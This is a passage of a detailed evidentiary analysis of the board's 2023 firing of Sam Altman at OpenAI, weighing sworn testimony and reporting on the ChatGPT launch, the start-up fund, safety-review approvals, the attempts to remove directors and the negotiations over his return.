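These accounts are consistent if the directors lost confidence in Altman slowly but spent very little time checking what they had heard. In his memo, Sutskever suggested that they talk to several people at OpenAI, but he didn't know whether anyone had. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to some of them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The directors would have had plenty of time for a few interviews in the weeks that Toner describes, although each one would have increased the risk that Altman would find out.

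The directors hurried mainly because they didn't trust Altman and so expected him to stop them if he could. They had no vote to spare, and he was trying to get Toner off the board. If an ally had replaced her, they would no longer have had the votes to fire him. Nothing outside the company required them to act on 17 November.

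## The disputed conduct: ChatGPT's launch, the start-up fund and safety approvals

In deposition extracts published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer listed six incidents, and McCauley agreed that each had contributed to the firing. Two concerned who should sit on the board and what Altman told directors about each other. The other four concerned OpenAI's products: the launch of ChatGPT, three features of its GPT-4 model, a Microsoft test in India, and legal advice about a later model called GPT-4 Turbo. Toner testified about another grievance, Altman's control of OpenAI's start-up fund.

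Most of McCauley's answers were a simple "yes" to questions the lawyer had worded. Her answers are good evidence that these incidents mattered to her, but they add little about what happened in each one.

### Who knew about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner made the remark that Hetzner's headline reported as "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" on a podcast. She later repeated the substance under oath in a deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026.

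Reporters described that testimony in slightly different ways. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, wrote that Toner found out by seeing screenshots on Twitter. According to the Business Insider report that Slashdot reproduces, she first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both could be true if she looked on Twitter after hearing about the employee's question. She didn't hear about the release from Altman in either version, and the employee who asked seems to have suspected that the directors hadn't been told.

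When Toner said "we", she was presumably speaking for the outside directors, who then also included Hoffman, Hurd and Shivon Zilis. She can't have meant the whole board, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to tell the board beforehand was one of her reasons for firing him. Less is known about what D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd had heard.

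Zilis gave the strongest support for Toner's account. She told the jury that she and the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". According to Robertson and colleagues, she said it was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. If she is right, the directors complained at the time, so Toner did not invent the grievance after losing her seat.

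Zilis had left the board well before the firing, so she had no vote to justify. After the firing, she sent Altman a message telling him she cared about him "as a person first and foremost". But she is the mother of several of Musk's children, Musk's side called her as a witness, and his lawyers represented her. Lopatto also noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. A complaint emailed in December 2022 would be better evidence than her memory, but the trial coverage doesn't quote one.

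Altman gave Bloomberg a more direct answer than he had given in Geneva. In the extract that Zvi Mowshowitz published, he said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the claim that he hadn't told the board about ChatGPT's launch. He conceded that he certainly hadn't told anyone "We're gonna launch this thing that is gonna be a huge deal."

Altman didn't say what he remembered telling the directors, or when. Perhaps he mentioned a coming release during a wider discussion and the directors didn't think it was important. He could then honestly remember telling them, even if Toner honestly remembered learning about it from Twitter. Their accounts would directly contradict each other only if he claimed to have announced ChatGPT to the board before its launch, which he hasn't done in his public answers.

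The omission was arguably minor. ChatGPT ran on a model that had been available for months, and OpenAI expected modest interest. By Toner's account, OpenAI had already shown the directors GPT-4, a more powerful model, in the summer of 2022. Chief executives don't usually clear every product with their directors. Toner herself testified that the board wasn't primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

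But Altman weakened that case a little in the same Bloomberg interview by saying, as Mowshowitz points out, that he had expected ChatGPT to do well and had "forced" people to ship it when they thought it wasn't ready. If some staff were resisting the release, the directors had reason to want to know, however small the expected audience. Mowshowitz thinks Altman did fail to inform the board properly, but he regards the launch as one instance among many and not a particular problem.

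Toner seems to have taken a similar view. She said she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and concluded from the episode that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Her complaint is about neglect, which is easier to believe than deliberate concealment because Altman could hardly have hoped to hide a public launch from his directors for more than a few hours.

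### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young companies that work with AI. In a typical venture fund, the investors are limited partners, who share the profits but have little say in how the fund uses their money. A general partner runs the fund, chooses the investments and is legally responsible for the fund, usually in return for a fee and a share of any profit. Whoever owns the general partner therefore controls the fund, even if others supplied all the money.

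Altman held that position in a fund of about $175 million that carried OpenAI's name. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the directors' surprise when they learned that he personally owned the fund.

Toner explained under oath, in a passage Heath quotes, how the directors found out who owned the start-up fund. D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest with OpenAI's own investors. He couldn't be expected to know every detail, but as a director he should have known who owned it. He emailed the board, including Altman, to ask about the fund's structure, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it.

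D'Angelo originally asked whether the arrangement was fair to OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering help and staff time, and its investors might not share in the benefits. The directors then objected that Altman hadn't told them about his position. He was supposed to be an independent director, which Toner defined as one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and she believed he had a financial stake in the fund.

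At the trial, Altman testified that he had never received money from the fund. Lopatto and Field reported his explanation that he "temporarily held the gp position" because he was the only member of the executive team without shares in OpenAI, and giving the role to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said that when companies in which he has an interest make deals with each other, he leaves the decisions to their boards.

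The tax explanation is plausible, though Altman didn't specify the tax problem in the reported testimony. It also shows how awkward his position was, because the lack of OpenAI shares that qualified him as an independent director was also, by his account, why he ended up controlling a fund that used OpenAI's name and engineers.

His sworn denial that he received any money is a good answer to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, and the trial coverage contains no evidence against it. The denial doesn't quite settle whether he had a financial interest, because venture funds often take years to produce profits and a general partner may be entitled to a share not yet paid out. The fund's partnership agreement would show whether he was entitled to one.

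Altman's answer does much less to explain why the directors had to learn about his position from D'Angelo's emails. A temporary arrangement made for tax reasons would have been easy to describe to a board, especially if it was harmless. Altman may have thought of it as just paperwork. Toner doesn't say that he lied when D'Angelo asked, and the truth seems to have come out fairly quickly once someone asked.

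Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman had disclosed to the board their investments in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, when OpenAI was considering a deal with it. Altman is Helion's largest investor. Zilis still disliked the proposed deal, which she said "felt super out of left field". The disclosure counts against the idea that Altman routinely hid his investments, but it also makes his silence about the fund harder to explain as ignorance of what a board needs to know.

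### What the safety review board did

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the safety review board, formally the Deployment Safety Board, to approve powerful models before either company released them. It was separate from the board of directors, although some witnesses and reporters call both "the board".

The panel's approval did not guarantee that a model was safe. Toner told the jury that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for danger, and that the panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors couldn't test the models themselves, so to find out whether anyone had checked a release, they had to ask what the panel had decided, and they usually relied on Altman for the answer.

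The directors' complaints about the panel come from three separate incidents. Altman allegedly told the directors that the panel had approved features it hadn't approved, failed to tell them that Microsoft had bypassed it in India, and later told Murati that a model didn't need its approval.

### The GPT-4 features

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Hagey describes the additions as "somewhat controversial". Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had approved only one. The other two would have let customers use the model as a personal assistant and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, which can weaken its built-in safeguards.

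McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the three features "was a factor" in the firing. But the lawyer asked only about his "representation" that the panel had approved them, and didn't ask whether it was true. The evidence that it was false comes from Toner's check of the documents, as Hagey reported it. Those documents should show what the panel had approved by the date of the meeting.

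They couldn't show what Altman believed. He may have relied on a colleague who was wrong, or treated approvals he expected as ones he already had. Mark Jacobstein, an older colleague at Loopt, Altman's first company, told Hagey about a tendency there to confuse what Altman thought he could accomplish with what he had already done. Someone with that habit could unintentionally mislead a board about a safety check.

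This is one of the more serious charges, even on the kindest reading. Altman gave his directors a definite answer about a safety process, and they had good reason to rely on it. By this account, his answer was wrong about two of the three features, and the directors found out only because Toner asked for proof. The coverage of Altman's interviews and testimony doesn't include a specific reply from him.

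### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in a version of its Bing search engine before the safety review board had approved it. *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* says that Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported it. The letter cites the test as evidence that OpenAI's leaders put profit ahead of safety.

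The jury heard about it from Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI from 2021 until 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model itself didn't present a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher at the time, recalled that the review was "completely ignored".

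Campbell seems a fair witness. Although Musk's side called her, she agreed that OpenAI probably had a better approach to safety than xAI, and she had signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

Microsoft ran the test, so Altman is accused only of not telling the directors about it. McCauley learned of it as she was leaving the same December meeting where Altman had vouched for the GPT-4 features. An employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. McCauley later confirmed under oath that this omission was one of the incidents behind the firing.

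The charge depends on whether Altman knew about the test by then, which the public evidence doesn't establish. He probably did, since the news had reached an ordinary employee who assumed a director might have heard it too. But Microsoft's mistaken denial suggests that people inside these companies could be confused about what had gone live and who had approved it.

If Altman did know that Microsoft had just released GPT-4 without waiting for the panel, he chose a bad time not to mention it. He was telling the directors that the panel had approved the model's new features, and they would surely have wanted to hear about the release. The coverage records no specific reply from him about either the release or the features.

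### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

Murati testified in a deposition that in 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety review board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

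Peters doesn't name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyer who questioned McCauley about the same claim also used that name.

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer. In the testimony that Peters reports, she said there was "misalignment" between Kwon's account of the legal advice and Altman's. She sent the model through the panel anyway, as a precaution.

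A Slack message from the time supports her account. When she asked Kwon about it, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Sutskever included the exchange in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board).

Sutskever, however, relied only on Murati's screenshots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he never spoke to Kwon about the matter and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. McCauley also knew of the incident from screenshots. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all testified about it, but only Murati had first-hand knowledge, so the other two add very little to her account.

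Her account is still strong, because she was the person Altman spoke to, she checked what he said at the time, and she gave her evidence under oath. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but she was also critical of how the board handled the firing. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that she had wanted Altman back because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said her criticism of him was "completely management related", and concerned the chaos he created, not safety.

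She can say that Altman's account of the legal advice didn't match Kwon's, but she can't prove that Altman lied. He may have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon or heard what he wanted to hear. Kwon wrote that he was confused about where Altman had got the idea, which fits a misunderstanding about as well as it fits a lie. It would help to know whether the two men had discussed the model and what they said. If they had never discussed it, a misunderstanding would be much harder to believe.

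An OpenAI representative later called the matter "not a big deal". That fairly describes the consequences, since the model went through the panel, but it doesn't explain why Altman gave Murati, his chief technology officer, a wrong account of what the lawyers had said about a safety check. On the stand, Altman said he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest, including Murati. In the reported exchanges, he didn't address her example.

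Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that a lawyer also asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her. She replied, "Not always." Harrison Dupré leaves out that Murati sent the model for review, so a reader could easily think OpenAI had released it unchecked.

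Business Insider made a more serious mistake in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. It reported McCauley as testifying that Altman wrongly said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review "before its launch in India". This combines two incidents that the lawyer asked McCauley about in separate questions. Microsoft's test in India took place in 2022 and involved GPT-4, which was released there without review, but Altman is not reported to have lied about legal advice in that case. GPT-4 Turbo did get its review. Combining the incidents implies that Altman lied about legal advice and a model then reached the public in India without a safety review, which none of these witnesses alleged.

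### "The full picture"

In his general defence, Altman told Bloomberg that he hadn't been "sneaky" and that the board had lacked "the full picture" because the company was moving fast.

This explanation works best for ChatGPT. A company preparing a much more powerful model could easily neglect to tell its part-time directors about the release of what it regards as a minor research preview. The explanation could also apply to India, if Altman hadn't heard about the test or had lost track of it. But he would need to say so, because he had plenty of time to mention the test during hours of briefing.

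The speed of events is a poor explanation for why Altman did not tell the board about his position in the start-up fund, because he could have disclosed it in one sentence at any board meeting. His tax explanation is a better defence, at least against the suggestion that he was making money from the fund.

His defence fails for the GPT-4 features. If Toner read the documents correctly, Altman gave the directors false information about them, not just incomplete information. Haste might explain the mistake, but then his defence should be that he was wrong, and he hasn't said that in public.

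That explanation also doesn't apply to what he told Murati. She was the chief technology officer, not an outside director struggling to keep up. She was working on the release herself and found the problem by asking the lawyer. An honest misunderstanding with Kwon would be a much better explanation, but Altman or Kwon would have to offer it.

| Charge against Altman | Evidence | His reply | Status |
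|---|---|---|---|
| He launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley and Zilis | He remembers it differently, but didn't present it as a major event | At least three outside directors say they had no notice; what he told the board, if anything, is unresolved |
| He didn't disclose his control of the start-up fund | Toner's sworn account of D'Angelo's email exchange | Under oath: temporary, for tax reasons, and he received no money | His control is undisputed; his reply doesn't explain the non-disclosure |
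| He wrongly said the safety review board had approved three GPT-4 features | Toner's check of the documents, as Hagey reported it; McCauley's sworn confirmation that his statement was a factor | No specific reply reported | The statement was probably false; whether he knew is unresolved |
| He didn't tell directors about Microsoft's test in India | Sworn testimony from Campbell on the test and McCauley on his silence | No specific reply reported | The test happened; when he learned of it is unclear |
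| He falsely told Murati that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Murati's sworn testimony; Kwon's Slack message | General disagreement with the witnesses; an OpenAI representative called it "not a big deal" | His account conflicted with Kwon's; whether he lied or misunderstood is unresolved |

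## The attempt to remove directors

The other two incidents on McCauley's list concerned the board. One was the stalled search for new directors. The other was something Altman allegedly told Sutskever about McCauley while trying to get Toner to leave. Altman has admitted more about this than about any of the other charges, but he has never admitted saying anything false.

### From "grace and care" to "get them off the board"

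The admission first appeared in early December 2023, when Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker quoted an unnamed person familiar with Altman's perspective. The person said Altman acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed. The person also said Altman hadn't tried to manipulate the board.

Altman apologised on X on 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI announced the result of the outside review. He wrote that he had believed a former director was "harming openai", and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He didn't name the director, but he almost certainly meant Toner. D'Angelo was still on the board, and nobody has reported a similar quarrel with McCauley.

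He was less conciliatory about other people that day, telling reporters he was disheartened that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm OpenAI and "pit us against each other", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of pitting his executives against one another.

Altman apologized for his manner but didn't withdraw his claim that the director had been harming the company. He also didn't say what he had done to her, so a reader who knew nothing else might have imagined a harsh email or a raised voice.

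In March, Altman had mentioned one director and a badly handled situation. He was much plainer ten months later, when he told Bloomberg that he had had issues with "various board members" over "conflicts or otherwise problematic behavior", as Futurism quotes him, and that they disliked "the way that I tried to get them off the board".

Altman's statements about trying to remove directors are fairly consistent. From December 2023 to January 2025, he or someone speaking for him accepted that he had handled it badly but maintained that he had good reasons. Over time, he added how many directors he had tried to remove and what his aim was.

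### D'Angelo, April 2023

The first attempt described under oath targeted D'Angelo. In the deposition extracts Heath published, Toner said D'Angelo had become a more engaged director after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. He asked whether the others agreed.

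The alleged conflict was Quora's chatbot service, Poe. Toner was surprised, because the directors had recently discussed in some detail which conflicts they would accept. They had decided against accepting close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Poe only offered models trained by other companies, including OpenAI.

When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner then spoke to Altman by phone and urged him to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone discussed removing D'Angelo. Altman agreed, but Toner says she later found out that he had either never had the conversation or had it without trying to solve the problem. By her account, Altman told D'Angelo that the only thing he disliked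 about Poe was its use of models from Anthropic, a competitor.

Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had started to supervise them more closely. This is her inference, and Altman had a reasonable case for the removal. A director whose company buys from both OpenAI and its competitors may learn things in board meetings that would help him as a customer, and other boards might well have been stricter about this. Altman also acted properly in sending his colleagues the proposal in writing and asking for their opinions.

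The change of reason is harder to defend. So is the promised conversation, if Toner is right about it, but she learned of it second-hand, and D'Angelo would be a better witness.

In November 2023, Altman posted a thread on X that defended D'Angelo over this same conflict and praised his openness about it. By her account, Altman had proposed removing D'Angelo over the conflict seven months earlier. He could have believed in April that the conflict was too large and still thought that D'Angelo had been honest about it, but his followers would hardly have guessed that he had made the proposal.

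### The empty seats

Hoffman and Zilis left the board early in 2023, and Hurd left in the summer to run for president. Altman told Fridman that the remaining directors couldn't agree on who should replace them. Toner explained in her testimony what they disagreed about.

Some directors wanted an expert in AI safety on the board. The candidates included Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with more experience of commercial start-ups. She agreed with the lawyer that Altman had been "dragging his feet", and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. McCauley testified that the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns".

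Altman's preference for directors with commercial experience wasn't misconduct. OpenAI was by then selling products to millions of people, and hardly anyone on its board had run a large business. The outside directors could also have ended the deadlock by accepting one of his candidates. But the new directors would supervise Altman, so he had an obvious interest in who they were.

Toner was more troubled that Altman, by her account, wanted to give Hurd's campaign several hundred thousand dollars of his own money while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner considered the proposal a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". However, Altman did ask his directors in advance and accept their answer.

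With only six directors left, a single seat could now decide the majority.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It is mostly about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that would leave the sender worse off if the promise behind it turned out to be false. A company can say it cares about safety and lose nothing if that isn't true, but holding back a finished product loses it money, which gives outsiders more reason to believe it.

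The paper compares OpenAI and Anthropic on this basis. It gives OpenAI some credit for the system card published with GPT-4, a long document describing the model's risks, but argues that the earlier release of ChatGPT overshadowed that effort and pushed other companies to hurry. It interprets Anthropic's delay in releasing its own chatbot, Claude, as a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

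Altman wrote in an email to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The New York Times reported the email in the week of the firing. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman's complaint was at least partly reasonable. A regulator or a journalist could quote the passage as the opinion of one of OpenAI's own directors, and most chief executives would expect a warning before a director published it. Sutskever's testimony also supports Altman. He called it a "strange" thing for Toner to do, even though he was not inclined to favour Altman's judgement that October. Two years later, he remembered that the paper had praised Anthropic but couldn't recall what the criticism was.

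In Toner's defense, her job was to research AI policy, and OpenAI knew that when it appointed her to the board. The passage was a small part of a long paper and relied on public facts. Her duty as a director was to the nonprofit's mission, and a frank comparison of two companies' safety records did not obviously conflict with that duty. She could also have told Altman about the passage before publication without breaching it.

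Whether Altman was right about the paper has no direct bearing on whether he was honest in complaining about it or in trying to remove its author.

### What Altman allegedly said about McCauley

Toner said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had "started lying to other board members" to force her out, as quoted in *OpenAI: Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. She said this happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already discussing whether to fire him.

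Journalists had reported the outline months before. In early December 2023, Duhigg reported that Altman had approached directors individually about replacing Toner, and that when they compared their conversations with him, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting the idea. About a week later, The New York Times reported, citing sources, that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that she called this "absolutely false" when they asked her about it. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey later reported that Altman had said this to Sutskever, who then told McCauley.

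All of these reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and sworn evidence has since supplied some of the missing details. Toner's charge is true only if Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone, McCauley had not said so, and Altman knew she hadn't.

A lawyer asked McCauley whether one incident behind the firing was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board". She answered "Yes." The word "misrepresentation" was the lawyer's, as in the questions about safety approvals, but here McCauley knew first-hand whether she had said this. Her answer is strong evidence that she hadn't. However, she could not know first-hand what Altman had told Sutskever.

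Toner couldn't know that first-hand either. Lopatto and Field reported on her recorded deposition as the jury watched it. They wrote that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner resign, and that this director said she never had. Their post doesn't name the director, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board.

Sutskever is the only person besides Altman who is known to have heard the alleged remark. OpenAI's lawyer asked him in his deposition whether he had talked to anyone about asking Toner to leave. He said he had discussed it "at least, with Sam", and had at one point supported it, but he didn't remember the specifics of the discussion. In the reported testimony, he neither confirms nor denies that Altman brought up McCauley.

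Sutskever also wasn't neutral, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. If McCauley learned of the remark from him, he may have overstated or misunderstood what Altman said. Someone repeating the conversation days later could easily turn a guess about McCauley's opinion ("Tasha would obviously agree") into a report of it ("Tasha says she should obviously go").

Altman could also have made an honest mistake. If McCauley had grumbled to him about the paper, he might have taken her to mean more than she did. But he hasn't offered this explanation in public.

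The alleged remark is important because of the vote count. Altman needed four of the six directors to remove Toner. Besides his own vote, he could probably rely on Brockman, who had supported him against D'Angelo, and for a time on Sutskever. D'Angelo was unlikely to be the fourth, given what had happened in April, so McCauley's vote mattered most. If Sutskever believed that she had already made up her mind, he would have thought he was joining a majority rather than creating one.

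There is no record of a formal vote on Toner, and Altman may not have counted votes this way. He presumably didn't know that the outside directors were discussing his future. Removing Toner wouldn't have protected him by itself, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have held three of the five remaining seats.

If Altman knowingly misreported McCauley's view, that is among the most serious charges against him. The directors depended on him for information about OpenAI's products, and some of what he left out may have seemed trivial to him. But they could learn what they thought of each other by talking among themselves, so a false report would have worked only until they did.

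### What he has conceded

Altman himself has conceded that he wanted directors removed. That was not wrong in itself, since a chief executive has to work with the board, knows which directors are useful, and may see a conflict of interest before anyone else. OpenAI's arrangement called for more restraint than most, because he had told the public that the board's power to fire him was a safeguard, and that safeguard is weaker if he chooses the board's members. But he was also a director, with a vote on who else should serve.

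Altman has also effectively conceded that he canvassed his colleagues. He couldn't remove a director alone, so when he "tried to get them off the board" he must have sought other people's support. Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he and Altman discussed Toner, and Toner describes the email about D'Angelo. Canvassing can't be the offence either, since the four directors spent weeks doing the same about Altman, and more secretly than he had about D'Angelo.

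Altman has not admitted telling one director something false about another. "Grace and care" and "the way that I tried" could refer to a lie, but they could just as easily refer to bluntness or impatience. The closest thing to a specific denial is still the anonymous statement from December 2023 that he hadn't tried to manipulate the board.

Altman's own denials have been general. In the Bloomberg interview, he encouraged Tyrangiel to ask any current director "if they feel like I've ever done anything sneaky". The offer was mostly safe because Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board, but D'Angelo was still a director and could have said something about April 2023.

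At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether he told lies to advance his business interests, and Altman said "No." Molo also asked whether he had misled people he did business with, and Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to WIRED. When Molo asked whether those people thought he had, Altman said he couldn't answer for them. Molo named McCauley among the witnesses who had accused Altman, but in the reported exchanges he never asked what Altman had told Sutskever about her.

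## The negotiations over his return

Altman has told the story of his return several times, always in much the same order. He says he accepted the firing on Friday, and that on Saturday two directors phoned about his coming back and he named his terms. He then spent a day and a half hearing that the deal was nearly done, until the board appointed Shear on Sunday night. Text messages from those days, many of them made public through Musk's lawsuit, support much of this account but also show Altman doing several things that he leaves out.

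### Friday

Altman gave his fullest description of that Friday on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that after a short spell of rage, he concluded that "the board gets to do this". He had always liked working with researchers more than running a company, so he began planning "a very focused AGI research effort" and got excited about it. It had not occurred to him that anyone might undo the firing. By that night he was talking to people about what came next. He also told the jury that he had accepted the decision before the directors reversed course, Daily Journal reported.

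The people Altman phoned reacted less calmly. Ron Conway was having lunch with the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi when Altman called, and Pelosi told Conway to "get out of here really quick". Josh Kushner, whose venture-capital firm Thrive was about to buy a large block of OpenAI shares, found a missed call from Altman. Kushner later said, "We just immediately went to war."

According to Farrow and Marantz in The New Yorker, Altman flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Conway, Brian Chesky and Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager with a reputation for aggression, joined by video and phone, sometimes for hours a day. Some of Altman's executives camped in the hallways, and lawyers worked in a home office next to his bedroom. Altman paused the work at six each evening for a round of Negronis.

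The phrase "government-in-exile" implies that Altman intended to return, which conflicts with the idea that he had let the job go. But he used it more than two years later, about an operation that may have been much smaller on its first night. The timing of events is better evidence. The board told him he was fired around noon on Friday. By his own account, OpenAI's executives told him that evening, "we're going to fight this." At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted to ask if he was free, and Altman replied that he was on a board call, according to court filings reported by the technology news site GeekWire. His acceptance therefore lasted less than twenty hours, and he knew for about half of that time that his executives were resisting.

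Within those limits, his account is believable. Chesky and Conway had to talk him out of starting a new company, which they wouldn't have needed to do if he had planned from the start to return. Calls to rich investors fit either plan. The version he gave at Davos, in which he hadn't "even thought about really coming back" until the directors called, is harder to believe. On Friday night he may not have wanted to return, but his executives had already raised the possibility with him.

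### The campaign

Thrive's purchase would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and let many employees cash out millions of dollars in equity. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Farrow and Marantz don't report that Altman asked Thrive to do this, and any buyer might hesitate after the chief executive has left and while senior researchers are resigning. Still, Thrive's suggestion gave the staff a large financial reason to want him back.

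That affects how to read his praise for them at Davos, where he said that carrying out their threat to resign would have "torched everyone's equity". By the time they signed, their payouts depended on his return. Pringle noted that Microsoft was also offering to match the pay of anyone who followed him. Signing was probably the safer financial choice for many of them, as well as the loyal one.

Altman's advisers meanwhile argued his case in public, which was easier because the directors said almost nothing. Lehane urged him to fight aggressively on social media, and has insisted that effective altruists orchestrated the firing. Chesky kept in touch with the technology journalist Kara Swisher and passed on criticism of the board. Altman and Nadella drafted a joint statement by text. Altman proposed "satya and my top priority remains to save openai", and Nadella suggested the less urgent "to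 ensure OpenAI continues to thrive".

The ugliest allegation about the campaign, which remains unproven, concerns Murati. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman conveyed to her that his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. If he did, he was passing a threat to the interim chief executive, whether or not he meant it as one. The reporters' source is one unnamed person "with knowledge of the conversation", who may not have heard it. Altman says he doesn't recall the exchange. The published extracts from his texts with Murati are friendly in tone and contain nothing like it, but they cover only Sunday evening to Monday morning.

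### Saturday

Altman's reply to Nadella's 7:42 text is strong evidence that he was speaking to the board on Saturday morning, because he wrote it to explain why he couldn't take another call. The reply doesn't show who called whom or what they said.

Altman has become franker about how he answered when asked to return. In March 2024 he told Fridman that he hadn't wanted to go back, then thought about the people, the partners and the shareholders and said, "here's the stuff I would need." He didn't specify his conditions. Ten months later he told Bloomberg that he had been "supermad" and had first said no, then "Only if the whole board quits." He said the demand had felt just, though he wished he had taken a different approach.

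The executives, including Murati, also wanted the directors to resign. This was hard to do quickly because the directors had to choose their successors before they left, and the two sides then argued over who those would be. Altman said each side had ideas that the other thought ridiculous. By Sunday, Bret Taylor and someone from Microsoft were in line for board seats, according to press reports that Fortune (2023) collected over the weekend.

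Microsoft was preparing for the talks to fail. At 8:25 on Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. The subsidiary could start as soon as the state office opened on Monday, and Microsoft would "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". In texts that Heath describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their shares under the plan at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included.

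That same night Jason Kwon told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back.

### "Real deception"

In the extracts from the Bloomberg interview that Zvi Mowshowitz published, Altman says the directors spent Saturday and Sunday assuring him that his return was almost done. They said they were waiting for legal advice and that lawyers were drafting the board's consents. When he asked if they were sure they were telling him the truth, they answered, "Yeah, you're coming back." They then announced Shear as interim CEO, which Altman called "real deception."

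His texts from that night show that his surprise was genuine. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages between Altman and Murati over the 14 hours from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. While Murati was with the board, Altman asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad?" and said that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she wrote. "Sam this is very bad." He asked to join the meeting, and she told him the directors didn't want him there. They wanted a new chief executive in place that night, a "rando twitch guy". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the "directionally very bad" exchange inspired many memes during the trial.

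Altman asked why the directors had then been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He was writing privately to someone in the room with them and had little reason to invent this, so his message is good evidence that at least one director had encouraged him. Kwon's memo suggests that others at OpenAI had heard much the same. Field dates the "directionally" exchange to around 2:30 on Monday morning, but that is probably not California time, because the board chose Shear on Sunday night.

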